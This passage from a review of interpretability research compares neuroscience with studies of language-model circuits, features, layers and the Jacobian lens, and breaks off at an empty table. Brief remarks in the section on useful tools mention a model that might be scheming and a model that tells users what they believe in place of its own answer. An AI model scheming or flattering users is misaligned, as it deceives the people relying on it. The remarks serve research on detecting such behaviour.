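The case against single units also rested partly on poor comparisons. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, asked how many MLP units Llama 3.1 8B needs for subject-verb agreement. After "The secretaries near the cars", for example, the model should assign a higher probability to "have" than to "has". They used the four sentence templates from *Sparse Feature Circuits*. For each template, they used 300 sentence pairs to choose units and 40 others to test them.

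The basic measurement, m, is the average difference between the model's scores for the right and wrong verb forms. Researchers compute it for the whole model, then again after fixing some units at their average activity:

Faithfulness = (m with only the circuit active − m with nothing active) / (m for the whole model − m with nothing active)

Completeness = (m with only the rest active − m with nothing active) / (m for the whole model − m with nothing active)

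"Nothing active" means that every unit under study is fixed at its average. A perfect circuit has a faithfulness of 1 and a completeness of 0, so lower completeness is better. Suppose m is 5 for the whole model and 1 with nothing active. If the circuit alone gives 4.8, its faithfulness is 3.8/4 = 0.95. If the remaining units alone give 1.2, its completeness is 0.2/4 = 0.05. A circuit needs both tests because a model may have two separate groups of units that can each produce the right verb. Either group is perfectly faithful, but its completeness is near 1 because removing it leaves the other in place.

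Earlier comparisons had found units much worse than autoencoder features. Arora and colleagues closed the gap with two changes. Previous studies had used an MLP layer's outputs to the residual stream, each of which is a weighted sum over all the layer's units. The first change was to use the activity of the units themselves, before this mixing, which made the circuits about 100 times smaller. The same distinction weakens the BERT study as evidence about units.

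The second change was a better way to estimate which units matter. The usual method, integrated gradients, moves a unit's activity in small steps from its value in one sentence to its value in the other. At each step, it estimates how much the answer would change. This takes many passes through the model and tends to be noisy. Arora and colleagues instead used relevance patching (RelP), which they developed at the same time as *RelP* (2025) did. RelP makes one estimate, on a version of the model whose nonlinear operations are frozen at their current values.

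Freezing helps because the ordinary gradient can credit an input with more than the whole output. One step in Llama's MLP layers multiplies its input by a gate, a number between 0 and 1 that depends on the same input. For an input of 2, the gate is 0.88 and the output is 1.76. The ordinary gradient also includes the effect of the input on the gate, so the slope is 1.09 and the input's credit is 2 × 1.09 = 2.18. With the gate frozen, the credit is 2 × 0.88 = 1.76, which equals the output. Arora and colleagues used the frozen version only to choose units, and tested the resulting circuits on the original model.

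With both changes, about 200 of the model's roughly 459,000 MLP units gave near-perfect faithfulness and completeness. Units still did well when the selection method used only the original sentences, without their altered partners. The result removes one of the main reasons for preferring autoencoders, since units were just as sparse as autoencoder features and needed no extra training.

The circuit found by Arora and colleagues doesn't show that language models generally keep concepts in single units. Grammatical number has two values and matters in almost every English sentence, so a model can benefit from dedicating units to it. Superposition should affect rare features more. Fixing the other units at their average over similar sentences also preserves whatever those sentences have in common, which may include the information that a verb comes next. The circuit can therefore choose between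 "have" and "has" without containing the parts the model needs to detect that a verb is due. It also leaves out the attention heads that carry number from the subject to the verb. Arora and colleagues chose units for their influence on the answer, so some of the 200 may not respond to anything a person could name. They acknowledge that a reasonably full circuit still has too many units to interpret easily.

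*The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit* (Yao, Boguraev and colleagues, 2026) answers some of these doubts with a smaller model, Pythia-1b. The circuit it describes has 18 units and one attention head. Ten units are much more active at plural subjects than at singular ones, the head carries that signal forward, and the other eight units influence the verb. Fixing the circuit's activity at its average removed 78% of the model's preference for the right verb. Replacing that activity with activity from the matching sentence moved the preference 83% of the way towards the other verb. On 80 sentences adapted from Wikipedia articles, the figures were 73% and 82%, so the circuit doesn't depend on the templates. But it failed on templates with an added adverb, and the team used a good deal of manual judgement to choose its parts.

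Inside the head, a single direction out of 256 dimensions carried nearly all of the signal. The circuit therefore represents the concept with a few plural detectors at the subject and one direction on the way to the verb, so neither units nor directions alone describe the whole circuit. *On the Similarity of Circuits across Languages* (2024) describes a comparable arrangement in another model, where one influential unit promotes plural verbs when its activity is positive and singular verbs when it is negative. A list of the texts that activate this unit most would show only its role in promoting plural verbs.

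Of the findings on text, these circuits come closest to the curve detectors. They concern something simple and common, with a clear right answer, and researchers have tested them by intervention. For content of this kind, there is little sign that the methods transfer badly. But a circuit's parts may change during training. Yao and colleagues also followed ten training runs of a smaller Pythia model, and none had the same three leading heads early in training as at the end, although the models' accuracy changed little.

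### Circles and curves

Some concepts don't fit a single direction. Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) found in *Not All Language Model Features Are Linear* that language models arrange the days of the week in one circle and the months in another. A circle suits questions such as what day comes two days after Saturday, because the answer has to wrap around to the start of the week. When they moved the activity in Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B to another point on the circle, the models' answers changed to match.

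On such a circle, neighbouring days are 360/7 = 51.4 degrees apart. If a researcher finds the direction that points to Monday, Monday scores 1 along it, and Tuesday and Sunday both score 0.62 because each is 51.4 degrees away. The direction looks like a Monday detector with a broad tuning curve, but it can't distinguish Sunday from Tuesday. A second direction in the same plane, at right angles to the first, separates them. Any other pair of directions at right angles in that plane would work equally well, so neither of these two is special.

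*When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025), from the group that developed the features-and-circuits programme, describes a more elaborate case. It studies how Claude 3.5 Haiku continues a text whose lines all break at about the same width. The model has to track how many characters it has written since the last break, although it receives tokens and not characters. It represents the count as a position on a curve that winds through about six dimensions. The curve is a compromise between giving every possible count its own direction, which would need far more dimensions, and placing all counts along one straight axis, which would make 40 hard to distinguish from 41.

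An autoencoder divides this curve into overlapping stretches, with each feature responding most to one range of counts. These features are accurate but arbitrary, since a larger autoencoder could divide the same curve into more pieces. This may explain some feature splitting. Attention heads detect that a line is nearly full by rotating the curve for the current count so that it lines up with the curve for the line width when the two numbers are close. This computation is easier to follow in terms of curves than feature by feature, which requires a large table of interactions between ranges.

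The same problem occurs in vision models, where InceptionV1's curve detectors divide up a circle of orientations. Olah and colleagues could describe the detectors one by one because they already knew to vary orientation. Gurnee and colleagues likewise knew to look for a character count. If nobody has thought of a concept, a researcher may see its features as unrelated and not realise that they lie on one curve.

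### Useful tools or full explanations

Smith and colleagues argued from their negative results that if autoencoders were ever going to help with ambitious goals, they should already do something that simpler methods can't. Their team lowered the priority of autoencoder research but still recommended autoencoders for exploring a puzzling model or dataset. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025) extended the argument to the whole field. They want researchers to start from a problem that matters for safety, choose a measurable task that stands in for it, and use the simplest method that works. By this standard, a linear probe that detects harmful requests is a success even if nobody knows what its direction represents in the model.

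The strongest argument for this policy is that attractive examples repeatedly made autoencoders look better than they were, and comparison with a simple alternative exposed the mistake. The policy's weakness is that the verdict depends largely on the choice of task. Marks thought interpretability researchers had often picked tasks on which their methods had no realistic advantage. Marks saw more promise in tasks where nobody can collect examples that separate the good mechanism from the bad one. For instance, a model that gives the answer it believes and one that gives the answer its user believes will behave identically whenever the two beliefs agree. A probe needs labelled examples of the difference, but someone who understood the mechanisms might not need them. Another participant in the discussion doubted that such cases would arise often if developers put enough effort into collecting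 data.

In *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (2025), Leo Gao of OpenAI defended the aim of fully explaining how models work. Gao argues that understanding a mechanism is most valuable when behaviour can't settle a question, such as whether a model might be scheming, and that this understanding is more likely to carry over to future models than a tool tuned to present ones. Gao also argues that progress toward full explanation is measurable, because researchers can check whether a proposed circuit is small and reproduces the model's behaviour. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), Gao and colleagues trained models with most of their weights set to zero. The circuits they found were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models with similar predictive accuracy. This is progress by Gao's measure, but it depends on changing how developers train models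 and leaves open whether anyone can explain the models already in use.

Part of the disagreement is about how useful a partial explanation is. Marks suspects that if interpretability will ever be useful, an approximate version should be useful already. If so, the failures of autoencoders are also bad news for the ambitious programme. People who hoped to list every concept in a model and confirm that none was dangerous need a much more complete explanation, and Marks agrees that they have the most reason to be disappointed. *Methodological disaster zone*, a page from Stanford, objects to the talk of crisis, noting that researchers who study post-training, the stage that turns a text predictor into an assistant, also faced reports that supposed breakthroughs were spurious, but carried on working.

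## Are abstract concepts built up layer by layer?

Hubel and Wiesel's pooling model combines three claims about a hierarchy, each of which could be true without the others. Later stages represent more abstract things than earlier ones (abstraction), they build those things from parts that earlier stages detected (composition), and each stage has its own job (specialisation). The claims are easy to confuse because InceptionV1's car unit, which combines windows and wheels, seems to fit all three. But a late layer could represent cars by adding up thousands of weak clues, even if no earlier layer represented a wheel. A network could also assemble cars from wheels even if many layers jointly detected the wheels.

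### Visual areas and language areas

There is good evidence that the visual system builds up abstraction in stages. Signals pass from V1 through V4 to the inferotemporal (IT) cortex, which contains the face patches. In *Performance-optimized hierarchical models predict neural responses in higher visual cortex*, Yamins, Hong and colleagues (2014) optimised an image network to recognise objects, without fitting it to any brain recordings. When they compared its layers with cells in monkeys, the last layer best predicted the responses of IT cells, and a middle layer best predicted those of V4 cells. Yamins and DiCarlo (2016) argued in *Using goal-driven deep learning models to understand sensory cortex* that training a network on a hard enough task pushes it towards the sequence of representations found in the brain.

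These matches are weaker evidence for composition. The researchers predicted each cell's response with a fitted weighted sum of many units. A good prediction therefore shows that a layer contains the information the cell carries, but not that the brain and the network built that information from the same parts.

For language, researchers have mostly measured how much context a brain area needs. In *Topographic mapping of a hierarchy of temporal receptive windows using a narrated story*, Lerner, Honey and colleagues (2011) scanned people listening to a story played intact, backwards, or with its words, sentences or paragraphs in scrambled order. They looked for areas where activity rose and fell in the same way across listeners. Activity in early auditory areas did so for every version, even the backward one. Areas further along needed intact sentences, and some needed whole paragraphs. The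 window over which an area integrates speech therefore grows with distance from early auditory areas, much as receptive fields grow along the visual pathway. An area needs a long window to represent what a paragraph is about, but a longer window does not by itself make a representation more abstract.

This order is much harder to find within the language areas. Regev, Casto and colleagues (2024), in *Neural populations in the language network differ in the size of their temporal receptive windows*, recorded from electrodes inside the brains of 22 patients. They found three kinds of response, with windows of about one, four and six words, but these were mixed together across the language areas rather than arranged so that areas with only short windows fed areas with long ones.

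The brain also doesn't seem to handle words and syntax in separate areas. Fedorenko, Blank and colleagues (2020), in *Lack of selectivity for syntax relative to word meanings throughout the language network*, found in three brain-scanning experiments that areas sensitive to sentence structure were at least as sensitive to word meanings. *Distributed sensitivity to syntax and semantics throughout the language network* (Shain, Kean and colleagues, 2024) reached a similar conclusion by analysing each person's brain separately, and described the remaining specialisation as a matter of degree. Such scans measure small blocks of tissue that each contain a huge number of cells, so neighbouring cells could still specialise in one or the other. The results count against the idea, suggested by the visual hierarchy, that a series of areas with one job each processes language.

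### A pipeline in BERT

Engineers once built language software as a series of programs run in sequence. One labelled each word's part of speech, another grouped the words into phrases, and later ones worked out who did what to whom and which expressions referred to the same thing. Tenney, Das and Pavlick (2019) reported in *BERT Rediscovers the Classical NLP Pipeline* that BERT's layers follow the same order.

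"BERT Rediscovers the Classical NLP Pipeline" used a series of probes for each of eight labelling tasks. The first probe received only BERT's input vectors, and each later probe received one more layer. The gain in score from each added layer showed how much that layer contributed. The paper then averaged the layer numbers, weighting each by its gain. Parts of speech had the lowest average, followed by phrases, grammatical dependencies, semantic roles (who did what to whom) and coreference (which expressions refer to the same thing).

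An invented model with four layers shows how much this average can hide:

| Task | Gain at layer 1 | Gain at layer 2 | Gain at layer 3 | Gain at layer 4 | Average layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1.0 |
| Coreference | 4 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2.2 |

Layer 1 contributes more to coreference than any other layer does. Coreference has the later average only because its gains are more spread out across layers.

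*Does BERT Rediscover a Classical NLP Pipeline?* (Niu, Lu and Penn, 2022) argued that this happened in BERT. In the 24-layer version, the largest gain came within the first four layers on every task, and in the first layer on six of the eight. The average layer did correlate strongly with the order of the pipeline (0.93), but so did a measure of how concentrated the gains were (−0.87). Tenney and colleagues had also measured how heavily a probe relied on each layer when it could read all of them. The averages from that measure correlated with the pipeline at only 0.32, which is no better than chance for eight tasks.

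Niu and colleagues then built a probe that learns which layer and which token to read for each sentence, and ran it on ten tasks with 20 random starting points. Surface properties, such as a sentence's length, were easiest to read from lower layers. But without those properties, the rank correlation between layer and linguistic level fell from 0.50 to 0.13. They concluded that the evidence fits parallel stripes of syntax and meaning running through the layers as well as it fits a pipeline.

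The layer the probe relied on most also changed with the sentence and the random initialization, but the token hardly changed. For example, a probe for whether the subject was singular or plural read from the subject noun at nearly every layer. In a language model, it may often be more useful to ask which token holds the information than which layer detects it. Researchers who study image networks are used to asking about layers.

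BERT therefore provides some evidence of abstraction, since surface properties come first, but little evidence that each level of language has its own stage. Probes can't determine whether the later information is built from the earlier information.

Two example sentences may be the most revealing results from Tenney and colleagues. One begins "he smoked toronto in the playoffs". In the early layers, the probes label "toronto" as a place. Once they detect that "toronto" is what somebody "smoked", they label it as an organisation, which is correct because it is a sports team. In the other sentence, "china today blacked out a cnn interview", the probes first label "today" as a date and later label "china today" as the name of a television network. In both cases, a later and more abstract result seems to have changed an earlier and simpler one.

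### Why the residual stream allows revision

A plain stack of detectors has no good way to do this. In AlexNet or InceptionV1, each layer receives only the previous layer's output and produces a new set of activities in a new space. Once a layer has classified something as a place, later layers can't change that result. They can only outweigh it with other evidence, and they can't recover any detail the earlier layer discarded.

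In a transformer, each layer adds to the residual stream instead of replacing it, so a late layer can use a detail from the first layer directly, or cancel what a middle layer wrote. Suppose one direction in the stream stands for "place" and another for "team". After a few layers, the vector at "toronto" is (3, 1), which favours "place". A later layer takes account of "smoked" and adds (−2, 3), making the vector (1, 4), which favours "team". Later layers that read those two directions get the corrected answer.

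In *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025) looked for this kind of editing by comparing the direction of each layer's addition with that of the existing stream. The cosine of the angle between them is positive if the layer strengthens what is there, negative if it erases it, and zero if it writes something unrelated. In the invented example, the cosine is (3 × −2 + 1 × 3)/(√10 × √13) = −0.26, which indicates some erasing. We can't tell from the cosine that the layer also wrote "team", a limitation that Csordás and colleagues point out.

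In Llama 3.1 70B, the first layer's addition was almost unrelated to the stream. The next few layers mostly strengthened what was already there, and the rest of the first half mostly erased it. Around the middle of the model, layers abruptly switched back to strengthening the stream. So much erasing has no obvious purpose if layers only build larger things out of smaller ones.

### Removing and reordering layers

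The residual stream also lets researchers test whether layers are specialised by deleting one, since the stream then passes unchanged to the next layer. If each layer depended on something that only the previous layer could supply, the deletion should ruin the model's output.

Lad, Gurnee and Tegmark (2024), in *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*, deleted single layers and swapped neighbouring ones in older language models from the GPT-2 and Pythia families. The models kept 72 to 95% of their original prediction accuracy, except that deleting or moving the first layer was catastrophic, and swapping the last two layers did similar damage in Pythia. In the middle of the models, swapping two layers did less harm than deleting one. This suggests that many neighbouring layers make independent additions, because the order of two additions matters only if one layer uses the other's output.

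Lad and colleagues still propose that layers work in broad stages. In their account, early layers join pieces of words and names into whole items, and the next group builds up features of the context. From about the middle, layers turn those features into predictions of the next token, and many units promote or suppress candidates. The last layers sharpen the prediction. They describe the boundaries between stages as fuzzy and say the stages can overlap. Their results are also averages, so a particular kind of token may be processed differently.

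Some image classifiers share this robustness, as Zou and colleagues noted in their case against circuits, so it does not come from language. It seems to depend on skip connections, which carry a layer's input past the layer, much as the residual stream does. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023) cites earlier work in which convolutional networks without skip connections lacked this robustness. Olah and colleagues worked out their hierarchy of curves, heads and cars in InceptionV1, which has no skip connections. The neat stages they described may result as much from the network's architecture as from its training on images.

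The deletion results also come mostly from ordinary text, where many next tokens are easy to predict. A model could lose a rare but important chain of steps with little effect on its average score. Several earlier studies that Csordás and colleagues review found that models are robust to deletion except, notably, in mathematics, where one would most expect a model to need the result of one step for the next.

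### Whether deeper models compose more

Csordás and colleagues therefore concentrated on mathematics. They skipped one layer at a time in Llama 3.1 70B and measured how much this changed what later layers added. Skipping a layer in the first half changed their additions a good deal. Skipping one in the second half affected the current prediction but hardly changed what later layers added, and it made almost no difference to later tokens. Layers in the second half seem to adjust the next token's probabilities without building on each other's results.

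A model that composes should also need more layers for longer problems, because each step needs the result of the one before. Csordás and colleagues computed a score that rises when later layers matter more, using math benchmark problems of varying difficulty and questions that required linking different numbers of facts. The score did not rise with difficulty or with the number of facts. In a simple sum with several terms, the numbers needed for later steps were used no later in the network than the others.

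To find out what a larger model does with its extra layers, they also trained linear maps to predict the activity in each layer of a 14-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 model from each layer of a 1.5-billion-parameter one. Layers at the same relative depth matched best, such as those halfway through each model. This suggests that the larger model spreads the same kinds of computation over more layers, because if it had used the extra layers for new kinds, some should have had no good match. Tenney and colleagues had noticed the same pattern when comparing the 12-layer and 24-layer versions of BERT.

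These results are strong evidence against the idea that each added layer contributes a higher level of abstraction, though most of the experiments used only ten problems and the comparisons by difficulty used 20 for each level. They don't show that transformers can't compose. The first half of the model does build on its own results. When Csordás and colleagues trained smaller models from scratch on mathematics, later steps did use deeper layers, especially if the models did not also have to learn to predict the wording of the question. Training on general text may do little to make a model vary how many layers it uses. Csordás and colleagues note that writing out intermediate steps gets around the limit, because each written result enters the model again at the first layer.

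### From Dallas to Austin

The best-known evidence for composition inside a language model comes from an unfinished sentence that calls for the capital of the state where Dallas lies. Claude 3.5 Haiku completes it with "Austin". In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) found that the model both identifies Texas as an intermediate step and uses a learned association that links Dallas, "state" and "capital" directly to Austin.

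The researchers first trained a replacement for the model's MLP layers, made of 30 million features that are mostly inactive at any moment. For a given prompt, they calculated how much each active feature contributed to other features and to the answer. They then discarded the weak links and grouped related features by hand to produce a diagram called an attribution graph. In this graph, features for Dallas activate features for Texas, and features for the word "capital" activate features that make the model name a capital. Both routes lead to features that promote "Austin". Another link runs directly from Dallas to Austin, bypassing Texas.

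The graph describes the replacement model, so the team tested it on the original model. Suppressing the Dallas features weakened the Texas features but left the features for naming a capital largely unaffected, and the model named other state capitals. Suppressing the features for naming a capital made the model complete the sentence with something other than a capital. The team then took the California features from a matching prompt about Oakland. When they suppressed the Texas features and activated the California ones in the Dallas prompt, the model answered "Sacramento".

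The swap can succeed even if the model also uses the shortcut. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the route through Texas adds 4 to the score for "Austin" and the shortcut adds 1, while "Sacramento" starts at 0. Replacing Texas with California moves the 4 to "Sacramento" and leaves "Austin" with 1, so "Sacramento" wins. A successful swap therefore shows that the model uses the intermediate step, but not that it uses only that step. It also doesn't measure how much each route normally contributes, because the team set features to negative multiples of their usual values rather than just switching them off.

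This is a somewhat different kind of composition from the one researchers found in vision. A wheel is a visible part of a car, and the car unit responds to wheels in the right place. But Texas is not a part of Austin, and the word does not appear in the prompt, so the model has to retrieve it and then use it to retrieve something else. The idea of a circuit with intermediate features that researchers can label and change still applies here, but the idea that abstract things consist of simpler things in the right arrangement does not.

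The Dallas circuit is compatible with what Csordás and colleagues found. Two steps could fit into the first half of a model, and a model could reserve the same few layers for a second step whether or not a question needs one. The two studies also offer different kinds of evidence. Lindsey and colleagues chose examples that worked and call them existence proofs. Their method gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and even then it captured only a small part of what the model was doing.

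The graph also took the model's attention patterns as given, so it could not show why information moved from one token to another. Later work on Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread adds the contributions of attention heads to such graphs. Lindsey, Nanda and McGrath report that researchers from five organisations have replicated and extended the method. Arora and colleagues have traced a multi-step task of this kind using individual MLP units.

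### Arithmetic without steps

In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) studied how Llama 3 8B and three other models subtract when they have to answer immediately, without writing out any working. They found many simple rules that contribute to the answer in parallel, unlike the step-by-step method people learn at school, where they subtract the last digits, borrow if necessary and move one column to the left.

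Their main example is "226 − 68 =". One unit is active when the result of a subtraction lies between 150 and 180, and it raises the scores of the numbers in that range. Others respond to different patterns, such as an even first number. No single rule identifies 158, but several together can. The table shows how this works with four invented rules, each of which adds 1 to every number that fits it:

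| Candidate | Between 150 and 180 | Even | Ends in 8 | Between 140 and 165 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 148 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| 157 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| 158 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| 168 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 3 |

The rules can apply in any order, and none of them has to wait for the result of another.

About 200 units in each of the 16 middle and late layers were enough to reproduce most of Llama 3 8B's performance, and 91% of them fitted at least one rule the researchers had defined. Removing all the units for one rule lowered accuracy on the sums it applied to by an average of 29 percentage points, from 95%. The model could still answer many of those sums because other rules also supported the right answer. Removing units for several of the rules that should apply to a particular sum lowered accuracy much more than removing the same number of units for other rules.

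To find the rules, Nikankin and colleagues plotted each unit's activity for every pair of numbers, as a map with one number on each axis. This is very close to mapping a receptive field with spots of light. It works here because arithmetic, unlike most text, has two obvious properties to vary. They also checked which answers each unit promoted and what happened without it. A method like Hubel and Wiesel's therefore transferred well to a language model, but it mostly revealed a set of parallel detectors rather than a hierarchy. The units have a little more structure than the table suggests, because some respond to only one of the two numbers and seem to prepare information for later layers.

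The result may not hold for models that receive numbers one digit at a time. Llama 3 treats every whole number up to 1,000 as a single token, so its input doesn't contain the separate digits that the school method needs. The researchers also defined the types of rule themselves after looking at the maps, so they could have missed patterns that people don't recognise.

### The same task in pictures and in words

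Models that accept both pictures and text allow a more direct comparison than separate image and language models do. In *Same Task, Different Circuits*, Nikankin, Arad and colleagues (2025) gave three such models five tasks, each in a picture version and a text version. To test counting, for instance, they asked how many bananas were in a picture or in a list of words. For each version, they looked for the smallest set of attention heads and MLP units that accounted for more than 80% of the model's performance.

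On average, the two versions shared only 18% of these components. The researchers then divided each circuit into the parts that process the picture or list, the parts that process the question, and the parts that produce the answer. The picture and list parts shared almost no components. The question parts shared just 12%, even though the question was the same, and the answer parts shared 38%.

Different components can still perform the same function, so the team swapped parts between the two circuits. Swapping the parts that process the question and produce the answer reduced performance only a little. But swapping the parts that process the picture and the list left performance no better than with randomly chosen components. The models therefore extract content from pictures and text in different ways, then process it similarly, using largely different components.

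This limits what researchers can carry over from images to text, even within one model. A list of the units that matter for counting objects in a picture would be a poor guide to how the same model counts words. A description of what those units do would be more useful, at least for the later steps.

In deeper layers, the activity at the picture's tokens became more like the activity at the matching words, as one would expect if later layers represent more abstract content. But most of this change came after the model had already moved information from the picture to later tokens. So the researchers copied the picture's activity from a late layer back into an earlier one and let the model continue from there. With the best pair of layers for each model and task, accuracy on the picture versions rose by an average of 4.6 percentage points, closing about a third of the gap with text. Doing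 the same with text usually helped less, so the extra computation alone probably doesn't explain the gain. The earlier layers could evidently use activity that normally appears only much later, which would be very unlikely if each layer could handle only the output of the one before it.

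## Can a system that acts over time be read from its response to single inputs?

Hubel and Wiesel characterised each cell by the stimuli that excite it, an approach that suits a system that mainly registers what is in front of it. But a monkey reaching for fruit also has neural activity that prepares the movement, and an agent partway through a task has activity left over from earlier steps. In such systems, the same input can have different effects at different moments, so a list of what excites a unit may leave out much of what the unit does. Neuroscientists encountered this problem in motor cortex, which helps plan and control movement.

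### Cells that change their preferences

In the early 1980s Apostolos Georgopoulos and collaborators recorded from motor cortex while monkeys moved a handle in different directions. Many cells fired most for one direction and less as the movement turned further from it, much as cells in visual cortex respond to the angle of a line. Other researchers linked the cells' firing to position, speed or muscle force, and disagreed about which of these the cells represented.

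Churchland, Cunningham and colleagues (2012), in *Neural population dynamics during reaching*, traced this way of thinking to research on primary visual cortex and doubted that the comparison held. They contrasted two kinds of model:

rₙ(t) = fₙ(direction, speed, position, …)

dr/dt = f(r(t)) + u(t)

One model of neural activity during movement treats each cell's firing rate at a given time as a function of properties of the movement. In a second model, the way all the cells' firing rates change next depends largely on their current rates, and also on input from elsewhere. A cell may then look tuned to a movement only because the population passes through different states for different movements.

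A population whose state rotates shows how misleading tuning can then be. Suppose two numbers describe the state, and each step turns it by 90 degrees, so that (1, 0) becomes (0, 1) and then (−1, 0). Reach A starts from (1, 0) and reach B from (−1, 0). One cell's rate, measured from its average, follows the first number:

| | While preparing | One step later | Two steps later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reach A | 1 | 0 | −1 |
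| Reach B | −1 | 0 | 1 |

The cell prefers A, then neither, then B, although the rule behind its activity never changes.

Real cells in motor cortex behave rather like this. A cell's preferences while the monkey prepares a reach have almost no correlation, on average, with its preferences during the reach. But when Churchland and colleagues combined cells from four monkeys, the population's state rotated in the same direction for every reach, even opposite ones, and the preparatory activity set the starting point. A single plane of rotation captured an average of 28% of the variation in the data. Simulated cells tuned to velocity produced no consistent rotation.

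Later work made the rotations harder to interpret. Michaels, Dann and Scherberger (2016) showed in *Neural Population Dynamics during Reaching Are Better Explained by a Dynamical System* that velocity-tuned cells produce rotations if some lead the movement and others lag behind it by varying amounts, though their statistical test still favoured the dynamical model. *Rotational dynamics in motor cortex are consistent with a feedback controller* (2021) reported rotations in an area that receives signals from the body, and in the motion of the arm itself. A population whose activity rotates therefore need not be generating the rotation. Population trajectories describe motor cortex more simply than tuning curves do, but several mechanisms can produce the same trajectory.

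### The same input in two contexts

Prefrontal cortex gives a clearer example of an input whose effect depends on the brain's state when it arrives. In *Context-dependent computation by recurrent dynamics in prefrontal cortex* (2013), Mante, Sussillo and colleagues showed coloured, moving dots to two monkeys and cued them to report either the main direction of motion or the main colour. One would expect the brain to filter out the irrelevant property before it reached the cells that make the choice.

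The recordings did not fit that expectation. Strong motion that the monkey was supposed to ignore moved the population's activity further along its "motion" axis than moderate motion that the monkey was supposed to report. Yet the strong motion had almost no effect on the monkey's choice, while the moderate motion had a large effect. A researcher who knew only how strongly the population responded to motion could not have told whether motion would influence the choice.

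To find a mechanism that could do this, Mante and colleagues trained an artificial network of interconnected units on the same task. The network's solution had two main parts, a line attractor and a "selection vector". The line attractor is a row of states in which the network can rest, each standing for a different amount of accumulated evidence. An input pushes the network off this line, and the network then settles back onto it, perhaps at a different place. The selection vector, which changes with the context, determines how far along the line the network moves.

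In a made-up version, three numbers stand for choice, motion and colour, and a pulse of motion changes the network's state from (0, 0, 0) to (0, 1, 0). In the motion context, the selection vector is (1, 1, 0). Multiplying the matching entries of the state and the vector and adding the results gives 1, so the network settles at (1, 0, 0), one step closer to a choice. In the colour context, the vector is (1, 0, 1), so the same calculation gives 0 and the network returns to (0, 0, 0). The network's immediate response to the motion is the same in both contexts, and its states differ only afterwards.

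The trained network shows that such a mechanism can work, but not that the brain uses it. The recordings were also less clear for colour in one of the monkeys. In a follow-up, *Prefrontal cortex exhibits multidimensional dynamic encoding during decision-making*, Aoi, Mante and Pillow (2020) found that the representations change over time, with steady accumulation at first and rotation later, so fixed axes for motion, colour and choice are a simplification.

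### Ramps that may be steps

Researchers usually average a cell's activity over many repeated trials, and the average can show a process that occurs in none of them. Suppose a cell jumps from 10 to 30 spikes a second in each of four trials, after 150 milliseconds in the first, 350 in the second, 550 in the third and 750 in the fourth. The average rate is 10 at 100 milliseconds, 15 at 300, 20 at 500, 25 at 700 and 30 at 900. The average suggests a gradual rise, although the cell's rate changed in a single jump in every trial.

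Activity in LIP, a parietal area, appears to build up gradually before a decision. Kenneth Latimer and collaborators argued in 2015 that on single trials, a sudden step described many LIP cells' spikes better than a ramp. Michael Shadlen and others disputed this, and Latimer and colleagues replied that the criticism concerned claims they had not made. A later comparison, *Discrete Stepping and Nonlinear Ramping Dynamics Underlie Spiking Responses of LIP Neurons*, used a more realistic model of spiking and again found that steps fitted more cells than ramps did, though its title attributes the responses to both. Recordings from many LIP cells at once have since supported gradual accumulation on single trials, so the question remains open.

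Interpretability researchers also average over many prompts, often hundreds, to find a direction or a circuit. The result may blend different things the model does on different prompts.

### What excites a feature and what it causes

In a language model, as in the monkeys' prefrontal cortex, the inputs that activate a feature can be poor predictors of its effects. For example, Arad and colleagues' late-layer feature made a model write about hair but did not respond to words for hair. In *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions*, Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues (2025) labelled features by what they make the model output. They either strengthened a feature and noted which tokens became more likely, or applied the model's final readout directly to the feature's direction. These labels predicted the feature's effects better than labels made from strongly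 activating texts. Combining both kinds of evidence best predicted both what activates a feature and what it does.

However, such labels mostly concern the next token. A feature that stores part of a plan may have no effect on the next token but a large effect on a token twenty positions later.

### The Jacobian lens

In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic (2026) looked for such delayed effects, guided by a theory of cognition rather than by vision research. Global workspace theory holds that many specialised processes in the brain work in parallel without our awareness, and that information becomes conscious when it enters a shared workspace that many of these processes can read. People can usually put the contents of this workspace into words, so the researchers searched for what a language model is in a position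 to say. They did not take a stance on whether models have experiences.

Their tool, the Jacobian lens, has two formulas:

J = average of ∂h_final(t′)/∂h(t)

lens(h) = softmax(W · norm(J·h))

h(t) is the residual stream at token t in the layer under study, and h_final(t′) is the residual stream in the last layer, at the same token or a later one. The fraction is a Jacobian matrix, whose entries give the rate at which each number in h_final(t′) changes as each number in h(t) changes. The researchers averaged these matrices over pairs of positions in 1,000 prompts. W is the matrix that turns the model's final vector into a score for every token, "norm" rescales the vector, and "softmax" turns the scores into positive numbers that add up to 1. The lens's output is the highest-scoring tokens.

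Suppose h is (1, 3), and W takes the first number of the final vector as the score for "spider" and the second as the score for "web". The logit lens applies W directly to h, so it ranks "web" first by 3 to 1. If the later layers typically double the second number and then swap the two, J·h is (6, 1), and the Jacobian lens ranks "spider" first.

Averaging separates a general readiness to say a word from effects that occur only in particular contexts. If a direction raises the score for "spider" by 4 in half the contexts and lowers it by 4 in the other half, its average effect is zero and the lens misses it. This limitation matters because the monkeys' prefrontal cortex seems to work by changing an input's effect from one context to another. The lens also holds the text fixed. It includes effects on later tokens already in the text, but not effects that arise when the model writes a different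 word and then processes it as input.

Each token has its own direction in each layer. Gurnee and colleagues define the J-space as the activity patterns made by adding up a few of these directions, typically no more than 25. The J-space accounts for less than 10% of the variation in a layer's activity.

### Five tests of a workspace

The researchers then tested, mainly on Claude Sonnet 4.5, whether the J-space has five properties that people associate with conscious thought. In most of the tests, they swapped one word's direction for another's and left the rest of the activity unchanged.

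| Property | Example | Result |
|---|---|---|
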